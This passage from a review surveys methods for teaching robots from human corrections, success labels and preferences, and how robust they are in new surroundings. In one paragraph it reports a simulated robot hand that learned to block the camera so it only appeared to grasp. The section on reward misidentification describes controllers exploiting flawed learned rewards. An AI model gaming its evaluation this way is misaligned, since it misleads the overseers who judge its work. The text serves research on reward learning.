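The first two rows measure the repair of known failures, because people had corrected the robot in exactly those conditions. Retraining the whole controller repaired these failures slightly better.

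The third row also includes positions that nobody had corrected. If the three difficult positions are among the 30, as the description suggests, they account for just over half of FlowCorrect's gain. Success at the other 27 would then have risen from about 55% to 63% with FlowCorrect and fallen to 54% with retraining. So the corrections helped a little at nearby positions, on the same table and with the same objects.

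Like other repairs, corrections can damage old skills. Without the gate, FlowCorrect's success across the 30 positions was 54.2%. Retraining the whole controller without the five ordinary successes cut success to 36.7%, well below the original controller, although success at the difficult positions still improved just as much.

FlowCorrect had the most trouble when more than an object's position changed. In the pouring task, the cup was shorter than those in the demonstrations. After ten corrected attempts, FlowCorrect's success with this cup rose from 0 to only 2 out of 10, while the retrained controller succeeded every time. In another case, two neighbouring positions needed nudges in different directions, and FlowCorrect applied the wrong one. Welte and colleagues conclude that small adjustments to the hand's path are less suited to changes in an object's shape.

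Welte and colleagues describe two other systems that also keep the original controller and learn an addition from corrections. *Compliant Residual DAgger*, by Xu and colleagues (2025), collects small corrections through an interface that yields to the person's hand, and adds force measurements for tasks that involve contact. *TRANSIC*, by Jiang and colleagues (2024), starts with a controller trained in simulation, so the real world is already a change of surroundings. People then correct the controller on the real robot. This is a useful way to adapt a robot to a known change, but the corrections come from the changed conditions, so success there counts as repair.

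*LaND* (Kahn, Abbeel and Levine, 2020) comes closest among these studies to a test in new surroundings. A small wheeled robot drove along sidewalks while a person followed with a remote control. The person switched off the robot's autonomy (a "disengagement") whenever it hit an obstacle or drove into the street or a driveway, or was about to. The person then put it back on the sidewalk and let it continue. The data cover 17.4 km and six hours of driving, with 1,926 disengagements, or about one every nine metres.

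LaND uses only the fact that a person took over, whereas HG-DAgger copies what the person did next. A network receives the current camera image and a planned series of steering commands, and predicts the probability of a disengagement at each step. Suppose the predictions are 2%, 5%, 10%, 30% and 60% for going straight, and 2%, 4%, 6%, 8% and 10% for a slight left turn. The probabilities add up to 1.07 for going straight and 0.30 for turning left, so the robot starts to turn left. It then takes a new image and plans again.

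Disengagements were rare among the 34,800 data points, so the method filled half of each training batch with examples that ended in one. It assumes that once a person has had to step in, the robot would stay in trouble whatever it did next. The robot therefore learns to avoid situations that call for help, but gets no examples of how to get out of them. This works better on sidewalks, where the robot can usually steer away early, than it would for a gripper holding a cup by the rim.

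Kahn and colleagues report that LaND outperformed both a controller that copied human driving and an earlier reinforcement-learning method, and that they tested it in places the robot had never seen. Testing in new places gives better evidence for robustness than testing on the training route, and the result fits the consequence drawn from DAgger's bounds. The robot met parked cars, bicycles, dense plants and sun glare while a person supervised it, so the disengagements came from varied surroundings.

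But the new places were still sidewalks, seen through the same camera on the same robot. It is also unclear how much of the result came from the disengagements and how much from the variety of places. To separate the two, researchers could train one robot on 1,926 disengagements from many streets and another on the same number from a single street, then test both in a neighbourhood new to both.

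## What do human success labels and trial-and-error learning add?

Correcting a robot while it works takes skill, equipment and constant attention, whereas a person can judge an attempt by looking at the result afterwards, such as whether a cup is on its saucer. But a success label contains very little information. In one of the tasks below, a robot has up to ten minutes to assemble a cardboard box. At 50 motor commands per second, a single yes or no may have to cover 30,000 commands. To learn from the label, a training method has to work out which commands contributed to the success or failure.

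### From a label to a marked action

RECAP, the method behind π\*0.6, estimates how much time each action gained or lost. (The name is short for "RL with Experience and Corrections via Advantage-conditioned Policies".) Amin and colleagues, at Physical Intelligence, published it in November 2025. One round has five steps:

1. The robot attempts the task several hundred times. People judge each attempt on several points of quality, and these judgements combine into one label, success or failure. In some attempts an operator also takes over to correct mistakes.
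2. The label gives every moment of the attempt a score, using the reward of −1 per step. A moment 200 steps before a success scores −200. Every moment of a failed attempt scores far lower, because of the penalty at the end.
3. A second network, the value function, learns to predict these scores, as the critic does in ROVE.
4. Software compares predictions 50 steps apart and marks each action as better or worse than a threshold.
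5. The controller trains on all the recorded actions, good and bad, with the mark as an extra input in words: "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative".

During deployment, the mark is always "positive", so the controller produces the kind of action that had this mark in training.

The quantity in step 4 is the advantage. For a stretch of 50 steps that doesn't end the attempt, it is

advantage = predicted steps left at the start − predicted steps left at the end − 50

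Suppose the value function predicts 200 remaining steps as the cup robot reaches for a cup. If the prediction is 120 after the robot takes 50 more steps, the robot has made 80 steps' worth of progress in 50, so the advantage is +30. If the prediction is instead 190, perhaps because the gripper slipped off the handle, the advantage is −40. A prediction of 150 would give an advantage of zero.

A positive advantage doesn't guarantee a positive mark, because the threshold varies by task. Amin and colleagues usually set it so that about 40% of the data from the robot's own attempts counted as positive. For folding T-shirts and shorts, they lowered the share to about 10%, because the controller trained on demonstrations folded reliably but slowly. Only unusually quick progress then counted as positive, and an advantage of +30 might have been below the threshold.

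Human corrections always get a positive mark, whatever the value function predicts. Amin and colleagues say this is reasonable if experts always correct well. Experiments by Teegavarapu and colleagues give some reason to doubt that they do. ROVE's critic also evaluates the human actions.

After each round, both networks retrain on all the data collected so far for the task. They start from their general pretrained versions instead of the versions from the previous round. Amin and colleagues found that this helped prevent gradual drift.

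### What the mark can and cannot change

From the marked data, the controller learns how often each action occurs and how often it earns a positive mark. Fixing the mark at "positive" then favours some actions over others according to Bayes' rule:

P(action | positive) ∝ P(action) × P(positive | action)

Suppose the cup robot grasps the handle in 30% of its attempts and the rim in 70%. If 80% of the handle grasps and 20% of the rim grasps earn a positive mark, the share of handle grasps rises from 30% to 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.14), or 63%. Raising the last term of the formula to a power β greater than 1 strengthens this shift, and with β = 2 the share would be 87%. Amin and colleagues use β = 1 by default and moderately higher values where they help, because high values can produce overly aggressive motions.

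The robot can therefore improve without anyone showing it a better grasp, as long as it sometimes finds one by itself. This formula gives an untried action a probability of zero, which no mark can raise. Amin and colleagues describe their system's exploration as largely greedy. New solutions come from randomness in the controller's actions and from people who take over control of the robot.

This limits what success labels can do in an unfamiliar place. The single-lab controller in *Universal Manipulation Interface*, which never succeeded at the café table or the fountain, would have received 20 identical labels there, and these wouldn't have distinguished the better attempts from the worse. Labels are much more useful for a robot that succeeds 20% of the time in the second kitchen, because its attempts there include both good and bad examples, and anyone in the kitchen can tell which is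 which.

### What π\*0.6 gained

Amin and colleagues compared the final controller with the same model trained only on demonstrations of each task. They measured success and throughput, the number of tasks the robot completes successfully per hour.

| Task | Time limit | Attempts collected for RECAP | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold a T-shirt or shorts | 200 s | 300 in each of two rounds, without corrections | Throughput up by 50%; success above 90% after one round |
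| Fold varied laundry, tested on button-up shirts | 500 s | 450 autonomous, 287 with corrections | Throughput more than doubled; failures roughly halved |
| Make a double espresso | 200 s | 414 autonomous, 429 with corrections | Throughput more than doubled; failures roughly halved |
| Assemble, label and stack a box | 600 s | 600 autonomous and 360 with corrections in each of two rounds | Throughput doubled, after a dip in the first round |

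The T-shirt task gives the best evidence of what success labels add on their own, because nobody corrected the robot during that task. The robot's success rate was already close to the maximum, so after the first round most of the gain was in speed. On the other tasks, the effects of labels and corrections are mixed.

Faster work may also explain part of the halving in failure rates, because an attempt that runs over the time limit counts as a failure. Most failures in box assembly were timeouts. A robot that takes 300 seconds per attempt and succeeds 60% of the time completes 7.2 tasks an hour. At 200 seconds and 80%, it completes 14.4. Throughput has doubled and failures have halved, but some of the new successes may be attempts that would previously have finished too late. Faster work is valuable, but it doesn't mean the robot copes better with an unfamiliar shirt or a new room.

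The training method mattered as well as the labels. Amin and colleagues also trained controllers on the T-shirt data with two established reinforcement-learning methods, and both had far lower throughput than the one trained with RECAP. One reached a reasonable success rate but folded much more slowly.

Amin and colleagues also report three long runs, in which the robot made espresso for 13 hours, folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours without interruption, and assembled boxes that a factory used for real packaging. Only the laundry run bears on changed surroundings, and it shows that the controller could work in at least one home it had not seen. But they give no success rate for it and no result for the demonstration-trained version in the same home, so the controller's pretraining alone might have been enough. Their controlled comparisons all use tasks the robot had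 practised, so these don't isolate any effect of RECAP in new surroundings.

Another experiment tested whether RECAP could remove a particular mistake. The robot had to fold an orange T-shirt with the collar centred and facing up. Each attempt began with the shirt lying flat in a position from which the demonstration-trained controller often got the collar wrong. After two rounds of 600 attempts, the robot succeeded 97% of the time.

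This is a strong fix compared with the earlier experiments, but training and testing used the same shirt and the same starting position. It is also unclear whether labels alone produced the fix. According to the main text, the robot learned without any corrections, but the appendix lists 280 and 378 episodes with corrections for this test, alongside about 1,000 autonomous ones.

### Copying only the successes

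HIL-SERL combined trial and error with human corrections a year before RECAP did. Luo, Xu and colleagues described it in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, a 2024 preprint that *Science Robotics* published in 2025. HIL-SERL's value network rates individual actions, whereas RECAP's rates only the robot's situation. The researchers tested the trained robots by forcing them to drop parts and moving parts during the task.

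Those disturbances resemble mistakes a robot sometimes makes during practice, such as dropping a part or knocking one aside. They therefore test recovery within a familiar workspace.

*Human-in-the-loop Online Rejection Sampling for Robotic Manipulation* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) argues that rating actions becomes unreliable with large controllers, because they output commands in batches and the number of possible batches is enormous. When the researchers used HIL-SERL to train π0, π0 learned to raise an arm to a target position but sometimes got worse with further training. It had trouble learning two harder tasks at all: packing detergent and inserting a moisturizer into its base.

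Their own method, Hi-ORS, has no value function. A person labels each attempt, the software discards the failures, and the controller learns to copy the rest, including any corrections. This rule treats some parts of an attempt very differently than RECAP does.

| Part of an attempt | RECAP | Hi-ORS |
|---|---|---|
| A good grasp before a later failure | Probably a positive mark | Discarded |
| A fumble before a later success | Probably a negative mark | Copied |
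| A correction in a successful attempt | Positive mark | Copied |
| A correction in a failed attempt | Positive mark | Discarded |

RECAP can learn more from each attempt than Hi-ORS if its value function is accurate. Hi-ORS discards the good parts of failed attempts, but it doesn't rely on predictions that could be wrong, and its label at least filters out corrections that didn't lead to success.

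Hi-ORS learned the moisturizer task in 1.5 hours of training on the robot and succeeded in 80% of attempts. When a learned classifier replaced the human labeller, it succeeded in 60%. Lu and colleagues suspect that the classifier sometimes labelled an attempt successful while a person was still helping the robot recover. When people labelled attempts but never corrected them, Hi-ORS succeeded in 0%.

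With only ten attempts per version, the difference between 80% and 60% could easily be due to chance, but the difference between 80% and 0% could not. On this task, success labels were useless until somebody helped the robot succeed.

The trained robot could also lift the part and try the insertion again, or go back for a better grasp, so its success rate rose when the researchers allowed more tries. More tries hardly helped a controller that had only copied demonstrations. This difference is evidence that Hi-ORS counters self-caused drift.

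The evidence on changed conditions is thinner. Lu and colleagues trained the robot with objects at the points of a grid and tested it with objects between those points. They report good results but give no figures, and the test covers only new positions in the same workspace.

### Does reinforcement learning hold up better than imitation?

The most direct comparison is a simulation study, *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025), which trained two versions of the open-source model OpenVLA to put objects on a plate. One version learned to copy 16,000 demonstrations produced by motion-planning software. The other trained briefly on 140 demonstrations, then learned by trial and error with an algorithm called PPO.

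Proximal policy optimization (PPO) has the controller make a batch of attempts. It then makes actions that turned out better than predicted more likely and those that turned out worse less likely, while limiting how much each update can change these probabilities. The simulator gave a reward of 0.1 for grasping and holding the right object and 1 for placing it, so no person judged the attempts.

Both versions trained with 16 objects, 16 tabletops and varied positions. The researchers then tested them under 15 changes:

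- Five changes were visual, such as new tabletops or moving textures laid over the image.
- Seven involved new objects, receptacles or wordings, or a choice between several objects or receptacles.
- Three involved position and movement: objects outside the usual area, a new starting pose for the arm, and an object that jumped to another spot during the attempt.

*Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (Poyarkov, Staroverov and Panov, 2026) repeated the experiment with a stronger imitation-trained controller, which learned from only 2,000 demonstrations and whose training stopped early. The table gives average success rates from both studies.

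| Change | Imitation, 2025 | Reinforcement, 2025 | Imitation, 2026 | Reinforcement, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 94% | 82% | 92% |
| Visual | 64% | 77% | 74% | 76% |
| Objects, receptacles and wording | 54% | 73% | 60% | 75% |
| Position and movement | 40% | 78% | 46% | 82% |
| All 15 changes | 55% | 75% | 62% | 77% |

Reinforcement learning's advantage over imitation was by far the largest when positions changed. In the 2025 experiment, it succeeded 80% of the time from new starting poses, compared with 34% for imitation, and 75% of the time when the object jumped, compared with 29%. The imitation-trained controller tended to continue its planned motion after a missed grasp or a jump, probably because the planner's demonstrations contained no such cases. The controller trained by reinforcement learning had made thousands of mistakes in training and had learned to try again.

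Which method handles visual changes better depends on the measure. Liu and colleagues describe reinforcement learning and imitation as comparable, and both retained 82% of their original success. But reinforcement learning started higher, so it also ended higher, at 77% compared with 64%. Against the stronger imitation baseline of Poyarkov and colleagues, its lead was only two points, and imitation retained the larger share of its original success. Liu and colleagues suggest that neither method makes a controller robust to visual changes beyond the variety in its training scenes. Trial and error on 16 tabletops gives a robot practice at grasping, but the robot sees the same 16 tabletops as one trained by imitation.

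Liu and colleagues trained imitation controllers on up to 64,000 demonstrations generated by a planner, but success with unseen objects and tables levelled off at about 16,000 demonstrations. They acknowledge that demonstrations from people might vary more than the planner's.

The experiment also leaves out the most relevant comparison, imitation learning with DAgger-style corrections. Those corrections would have given the imitation-trained robot the examples of recovery that its data lacked. The results therefore show that practice works better than copying smooth demonstrations when positions change, but not that it works better than learning from human corrections.

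Reinforcement learning needed a lot of practice to reach this level. After 1 million simulated steps, half of the full training, Poyarkov and colleagues' controller averaged 64% under the 15 changes, barely above the 62% for imitation. Adding a penalty for departing from the imitation-trained controller raised the average to 77% in the same number of steps. The penalty stayed constant for the first 100,000 steps, then faded to zero by step 300,000.

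Continuing from the imitation-trained controller without a penalty worked less well, with average success of 69%, and only 51% under changes of position and movement. The researchers suspect that a network is harder to change once it has closely fitted the demonstrations. How developers combine imitation and practice may therefore affect robustness as much as whether the robot practises at all. Most of these figures average two training runs, and some come from one.

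The Qwen Team's *Qwen-VLA* (2026) gives a less favourable example. The last of its four training stages was reinforcement learning, again with rewards from the environment. This stage raised success only from 25.7% to 26.6% on DOMINO, a test with moving objects for which the model had no specific training. The finished model scored 97.9% on LIBERO, where the objects stay still.

This is consistent with the good results with jumping objects. After a jump, the object lies still in its new place, and the robot can proceed much as if it were starting another attempt. To catch a moving object, the robot has to anticipate where the object will be, and practice with stationary objects does little to teach that.

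### When more practice makes a robot worse

Physical Intelligence ran RECAP with hundreds of attempts per round and a controller with very broad pretraining. Sala Sisó, Silvério and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap*, tried the method with much less. Their humanoid robot moved bags of chips from a box on a trolley to a shelf in a replica supermarket. It learned from 81 demonstrations, or about 51 minutes of operation. Over two rounds of RECAP, the researchers added human corrections and 116 autonomous attempts, 41 of which succeeded.

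| Controller | Success in 50 attempts | Average time per bag | Most bags in a row without a reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 32% | 24.3 s | 4 |
| After one round of RECAP | 42% | 22.4 s | 1 |
| After two rounds of RECAP | 22% | 21.1 s | 1 |

The rise from 32% to 42% could easily be due to chance. Confirming a true difference of that size would take about 360 attempts with each controller. The fall from 42% to 22% is at the edge of what chance could explain, and the final 22% isn't clearly worse than the original 32%.

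Most of the improvement came before any success labels were used. An earlier version, trained on the same demonstrations, never succeeded. Changes including more careful data selection, wrist cameras, simpler hand commands and smoother motion raised the success rate to 32%.

The last column of the table shows a loss that the success rate does not measure. The original controller could restock up to four bags in a row, but the refined ones put one bag on the shelf and stopped. They stopped because RECAP's value function gives its best score when a bag is on the shelf, so turning back towards the trolley counts as lost progress. Those motions get a low or negative advantage, and the controller learns to avoid them. This behaviour was consistent with the labels, but the researchers had to command the robot back to its starting pose after every bag. They suggest including the separate stages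 of the task in the value function, or always marking the return to the trolley as positive.

Sala Sisó and colleagues suspect another cause for the lower success rate after the second round. As the robot's own attempts made up more of the data, the human demonstrations, which covered the widest range of successful behaviour, had less influence. The value function also learned increasingly from what the controller already tended to do. Each round could then favour a smaller set of behaviours, and the next round's attempts would come from that set.

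In the invented example above, repeated rounds could remove rim grasps almost entirely. That would help in the first kitchen, but the robot might need a rim grasp in the second, where the cup's handle is against the wall.

An analysis of the humanoid's joint positions partly supports this explanation. The refined controllers spent more time in states that were rare in the demonstrations, although the combined data still covered them. Restarting each round from the pretrained model, as Amin and colleagues recommend, evidently didn't prevent this. Sala Sisó and colleagues propose keeping a fixed proportion of demonstrations in the training data, but they have not yet tested whether that would have prevented the fall.

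They also expect the method to help least where conditions vary most. RECAP relies on similar situations recurring, because the value function learns what usually follows from each one. A robot with a fixed base has nearly the same view each time it reaches the same stage of a task. The humanoid shifts its feet, turns at the waist and keeps its balance, so its view of the same shelf differs between attempts. With few attempts and many different views, the predicted values and the marks become noisy. Moving a robot between kitchens would presumably make this worse.

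Liu and colleagues observed the opposite of narrowing in their simulation. During training, the robot that learned by trial and error covered more of the workspace and turned its gripper in more directions than the one that copied the planner. The most likely reason for the different result is that the simulated robot practiced more and in more varied conditions. Every batch used random objects, tables and positions. At 80 steps per attempt, the 2 million steps in the reproduction come to 25,000 attempts, over 200 times as many as the humanoid made.

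The simulator labelled those attempts automatically and without mistakes. Real attempts took Liao and colleagues about a minute each. At that rate, 25,000 attempts would take more than 400 hours, and a person would have to be there to reset the scene and judge the result.

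## Do rewards learned from human preferences survive a change of conditions?

A reward model can replace most of the human judgments that trial-and-error learning requires. But it is also a learned network, so its rewards can be wrong in unfamiliar situations, just as a controller's actions can.

A faulty reward model can do harm in two ways. If the controller trains only in the first kitchen, it may pick up a habit that earns reward there but causes failures in the second. If training continues in the second kitchen, the reward model may misjudge the new attempts, so that practice makes the controller worse.

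### From comparisons to a controller

The method that Christiano and colleagues published in 2017 repeats four steps:

1. The controller makes some attempts, and software cuts short clips from them.
2. A person watches the clips in pairs and picks the better one.
3. The reward model trains on these choices.
4. The controller trains by reinforcement learning, with the reward model's output as its reward. Its new attempts supply clips for the next round.

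Step 3 uses the Bradley–Terry model. For each pair, the loss is

loss = −log σ(score of the chosen clip − score of the other clip)

The loss is 0.31 if the chosen clip scores 2 and the other scores 1, and 1.31 if the scores are swapped. Training lowers the average loss over all pairs.

The person giving feedback can judge only what the clips show. When OpenAI announced the method, it described a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to place itself between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The hand's apparent success depended on a single camera position, because a side view would have shown the gap between the hand and the object. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier to judge.

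### How correct labels can produce a wrong reward

The labels for the simulated hand were wrong. A reward model can also go wrong when every label is right.

Suppose the saucer in the first kitchen always stands by the window. Let x be 1 if the cup is on the saucer and 0 if not, and let z be 1 if the cup is in sunlight and 0 if not. People care only about x, but x and z are equal in every clip. In the second kitchen, the saucer is in the shade. The table shows how two reward models would score the cup.

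| Reward model | First kitchen: on saucer | First kitchen: off saucer | Second kitchen: on shaded saucer | Second kitchen: on sunlit counter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1x + 0z | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.3x + 0.7z | 1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

Both models fit the comparisons from the first kitchen equally well, and more comparisons of the same kind would never distinguish them. In the second kitchen, the model with weights of 0.3 and 0.7 gives the higher score to a cup that missed the saucer and predicts that people would prefer this result 60% of the time.

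Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, looked for this problem in three simulated tasks, in which a robot arm had to reach a target, feed a person with a spoon, or scratch an itch on a person's arm. They produced attempts of varying quality by mixing random actions into those of a good controller. A program then compared the attempts using the task's true reward, so the comparisons contained no human error. The reward models received exact positions, speeds and forces instead of camera images, including all the information needed to work out the true reward.

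Each reward model trained on 52,326 comparisons. The researchers tested it on 1,770 comparisons of new attempts, then trained a controller against it.

| Task | New comparisons predicted correctly | Success after training on the learned reward | Success after training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

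In most of the feeding robot's recorded attempts, the spoon approached the mouth from the front. The reward model should have rewarded a smaller distance to the mouth, but it rewarded movement in one direction. The two are equivalent until the spoon reaches the mouth, but the learned reward kept rising as the spoon moved past the person's head. The reaching arm folded up and spun, partly because fast joint movement was slightly correlated with high reward in the training data.

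On all three tasks, the bad controller scored higher than the good one on the learned reward, which it had been trained to maximize. For feeding, the totals were 277 and 124. Poor reinforcement learning therefore does not explain these failures.

Increasing the number of comparisons from 780 to 52,326 raised success at feeding from 6% to 60%, but success at reaching rose only from 4% to 10%, and success at scratching stayed near zero. On a fourth task, in which a simulated animal had to run, the reward model trained on the largest dataset did rank the better controller higher. Tien and colleagues put this down to the task's simplicity, since its true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed.

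The feeding problem became much worse when the reward model could not observe the food. The robot brought the spoon to the person's mouth but spilled what was on it. It succeeded 4% of the time, compared with 97% when the reward model observed everything relevant. The task was still possible, since a controller trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without observing the food. A reward model that works from a single camera could have the same problem whenever the robot's arm hides the object.

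### How training creates its own distribution shift

A reward model can predict 97% of test comparisons correctly and still produce a useless controller, because the test comparisons resemble the training ones. The reward model for the reaching task correctly scored a folded arm below an arm on the target. But the arm never spun as fast in the recorded attempts as it did under the trained controller, so the test could not show how the model would score such fast spinning.

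If the reward model overrates some behaviour, reinforcement learning makes that behaviour more common. Training therefore takes the robot out of the situations in which people, or here a program, made comparisons. This can happen even if the table, lamp and camera stay the same. It resembles the self-caused drift that comes from small errors in copying, except that drift can go in any direction, while optimisation tends to move the robot towards behaviour that the reward model overrates.

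Tien and colleagues compared the rewards learned by two sizes of network, measuring how far each was from the true reward on a scale where 0 means that the two are equivalent. The larger network's reward was slightly closer on the original attempts, at 0.210 against 0.233, but further away on the states that the controllers reached during reinforcement learning, at 0.707 against 0.598. A developer who chose between the networks using the original attempts would have picked the one whose reward was less accurate on those later states.

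Noise in the preferences can be just as hard to detect. Some reward models that correctly predicted 99.5% of held-out comparisons produced worse controllers than reward models that were trained on less data and predicted 98.5%. High accuracy on held-out comparisons therefore doesn't show that a reward model is safe to train a controller on, although low accuracy can rule one out.

### Testing in changed surroundings

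*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) includes tests in which the agents' surroundings changed. The agents moved around small grid worlds, so the results are evidence about reward learning in general rather than about robots.

In three of the six tasks, the misleading feature was a glass of water that the agent carried. The water settled when the agent stopped, and successful agents stopped at the goal. A reward model could therefore learn to reward calm water, which an agent can get by stopping anywhere. The other three tasks changed between training and testing. In 90% of training cases, the goal was in the same place or the key that the agent had to fetch was yellow, depending on the task. During testing, the goal could be elsewhere and the key could be any colour.

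The proposed remedy, IMPEC, repeatedly picks the attempt whose rank would reveal most about the reward model's uncertain weights, then uses comparisons to find its place in a single list from best to worst. Ranking 100 attempts this way takes fewer than 600 comparisons, and the finished list implies an answer for all 4,950 possible pairs. But one mistaken answer can put an attempt in the wrong place and make many of the implied answers wrong.

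IMPEC raised the average true reward from 3.5 to 7.2 on the task with a moved goal, compared with ordinary preference learning. The average rose from 10.6 to 11.5 and from 1.58 to 1.67 on the other two tasks with changed surroundings, both well within the variation between training runs. Chen and colleagues, who ran each method five times, describe their statistical evidence as not particularly strong. The results depended most on how many of the five runs learned to reward the misleading feature. An average over runs can hide this, because a developer who trains one reward model gets either a good one or a bad one.

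### Preference training for large controllers

Several newer methods for vision-language-action models do without a separate reward model. They derive a score from the controller's own probabilities:

score of an attempt = log(probability under the new controller / probability under the original controller)

Suppose training has made the preferred attempt twice as likely as it was under the original controller and the rejected attempt half as likely. The difference between their scores is then log 4, and the Bradley–Terry model gives an 80% chance that people choose the preferred attempt. Training increases this chance directly, without a reward model for the controller to exploit, but the ambiguity about sunlight and saucers remains. If every preferred attempt ended by the window, the controller could still learn to go there.

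*GRAPE* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) applied this formula to whole attempts by OpenVLA. A program supplied the preferences by scoring each attempt and pairing the highest-scoring attempts with the lowest-scoring ones. The score depended on whether the attempt succeeded, how likely the controller was to produce it, and how well it did on cost formulas that a language model had written for each stage of the task.

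GRAPE has the clearest tests in unseen conditions. On a real robot, it succeeded on 67.5% of attempts at familiar tasks, against 45% for the version trained only on demonstrations. Over all 30 tasks, which also included new visual surroundings, objects, actions and wordings, it averaged 50.3%, against 32.3%. In simulation, GRAPE raised success by 17.5 percentage points on familiar tasks, 9 points with unseen objects, 15 with new sizes and shapes, and 21 with new instructions. So training on preferences between attempts can improve a large controller even on tasks it didn't practise. It is less certain that human preferences would do the same, because people are less consistent than a formula and can't judge how likely the controller was to produce an attempt.

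*Robotic Policy Learning via Human-assisted Action Preference Optimization* (Xia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) inferred preferences from when people supervising a robot took control of it. People weren't asked to compare pairs of actions, because a real robot can't return to exactly the same moment and try something else. The method, HAPO, labels the ten actions before each takeover as undesirable and all other actions as desirable. Training makes the controller more likely than the original to take desirable actions and less likely to take undesirable ones. It gives more weight to desirable actions that the controller predicts badly and to undesirable actions that the controller still nearly repeats.

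The table shows success rates before and after this training.

| Change | Simulation, before | Simulation, after | Real robot, before | Real robot, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.3% | 45.3% | 65% | 85% |
| Position of the target | 12% | 26% | 25% | 55% |
| Background | 42% | 46% | 10% | 30% |
| Colour or texture of an object | 10% | 12% | 25% | 55% |

In the simulated tests, people had supervised 20 attempts under each of the same changes, so the gains come from fixing known failures. The gains for background and texture are also small enough to be due to chance. The gains on the real robot are larger. Across the three changes combined, successes rose from 12 in 60 attempts before training to 28 in 60 after it, which is unlikely to be due to chance. But Xia and colleagues don't say whether people supervised the 20 real attempts in the ordinary setting or in the changed ones. If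 it was the ordinary setting, the gains would be good evidence that human preferences carry over to new surroundings; otherwise, they again come from fixing known failures.

Another way to get pairs from a real robot is to record the action the controller was about to take when the person took over. Mo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OHP-RL*, pair this action with the one the person took instead. Training moves the controller towards the person's action and away from its own, while ordinary reinforcement learning continues.

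A second network, the gate, sets how much each preference counts. When somebody intervened, the gate's target depends on how much higher the critic rates the human action than the controller's current one. If the difference is 1, the target is σ(1), or 0.73. In states that the robot reached by itself, training pushes the gate towards zero, so the preferences should have little influence there. This is a sensible way to avoid mistakes, but by design it also limits how far human guidance can spread.

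OHP-RL succeeded in 100% of attempts at pressing a bell, 70% at pushing a ball and 68% at moving a sandbag, compared with 98%, 36% and 16% for HIL-SERL. When the bell controller learned from preferences alone, without a reward for success, it succeeded only 34% of the time. The success reward came from an image classifier, which could also make errors under new lighting.

Mo and colleagues tested robustness to changes in the human help, not in the room. Operators moved the sandbag robot to a generally safe area instead of back towards the right path. The success rate fell from 68% to 52% with the method that treats takeovers as preferences, and from 66% to 30% with one that partly imitates corrections. Treating takeovers as preferences can thus make training less dependent on precise corrections.

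*Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces PACT, a system that uses similar pairs to correct the critic. If a robot fumbles, a person rescues it and the task succeeds, ordinary training gives the fumble some of the credit. PACT looks for stretches before a takeover in which progress went backwards, and lowers their value if the critic rates the robot's action above the human's. It averaged 82.5% success on five real tasks, compared with 58.0% for HIL-SERL. These were the tasks on which people had intervened, so the result shows more efficient learning rather than robustness.

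### Preferences for behaviour the robot has never shown

A preference for behaviour that the robot never shows is harder to use. If the cup robot always carries the cup 10 cm above the counter, nobody can pick an attempt in which it cleared a 15 cm toaster. Rho, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *PrefPI*, get there in stages. In each round, the robot makes a batch of attempts and the preferred ones, such as the highest, go into a separate training set. The controller learns what distinguishes them from successful attempts in general, then exaggerates that difference:

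new probability ∝ old probability × (probability among preferred attempts / old probability)^w

This has the same form as the formula for RECAP, with "preferred" replacing "positive". The power w is 5 in the experiments with the large model π0.5, whereas RECAP's is 1 by default. With w at 5, a movement that is twice as common among preferred attempts as among all attempts has its weight multiplied by 32. Like RECAP's, the formula can't raise a probability of zero, but in practice the network generalises a little beyond the preferred attempts, and the next round can start from there.

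On a real arm, 150 labelled attempts raised the height at which the robot carried a cube from 10.7 to 19.8 cm, enough to clear an obstacle. Success stayed above 90% in most rounds. In simulation, the strongest steering reduced task success by 20% to 30%, although about half of the change in behaviour came before success fell much. On one task with a smaller controller, success dropped to roughly 30%.

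A program ranked the simulated attempts by speed, height or distance. The real-robot goals were just as easy to measure, so neither experiment shows how well the method copes with a person's changing or inconsistent preferences. Rho and colleagues use "out-of-distribution" to mean new behaviour rather than new surroundings. The experiments don't test whether a robot that learned to lift a cube higher would still do so under different lighting.

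Steering reduced success less when the original demonstrations were more varied. A controller that learned from demonstrations with carrying heights between 12.5 and 17.5 cm reached about 24 cm after steering and still succeeded over 85% of the time. Another, which learned from heights between 14 and 16 cm, reached only about 20 cm and succeeded roughly 50% of the time. If this holds more generally, developers should collect varied demonstrations even when they expect to refine the robot's behaviour with preferences later.

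### What could make learned rewards more robust?

Keeping the controller close to its original behaviour limits how far it can move into situations the reward model wasn't trained on. Tien and colleagues tried this by subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a separate network classified the robot's states and actions as unlike the original data. But the controller learned behaviour that scored well on both networks, and performance got even worse.

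HAPO and GRAPE compare the new controller's probabilities directly with the original's, so there is no separate reward model for the new controller to exploit. In HAPO's simulated tests, average success on the original tasks rose from 39.3% to 45.3% after HAPO trained the controller on data from the changed conditions. Success fell to 30.7% with a DAgger-style method that copied corrections, and to 33.3% and 35.3% with two other preference methods that also used the original controller as a reference. The reference seems to have protected old skills in HAPO, but it is not enough on its own.

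If the original controller never succeeds in the second kitchen, however, staying close to it preserves the failure. The fading penalty that Poyarkov and colleagues used in simulation is one possible compromise, because it protects the controller early in training and lets it change more later.

Collecting new labels as the controller changes deals with the shift more directly. People compare the controller's latest attempts, so once the arm starts to spin, the reward model learns that spinning is bad. Tien and colleagues added comparisons of ten new attempts in each of 50 rounds, but the controllers still performed badly.

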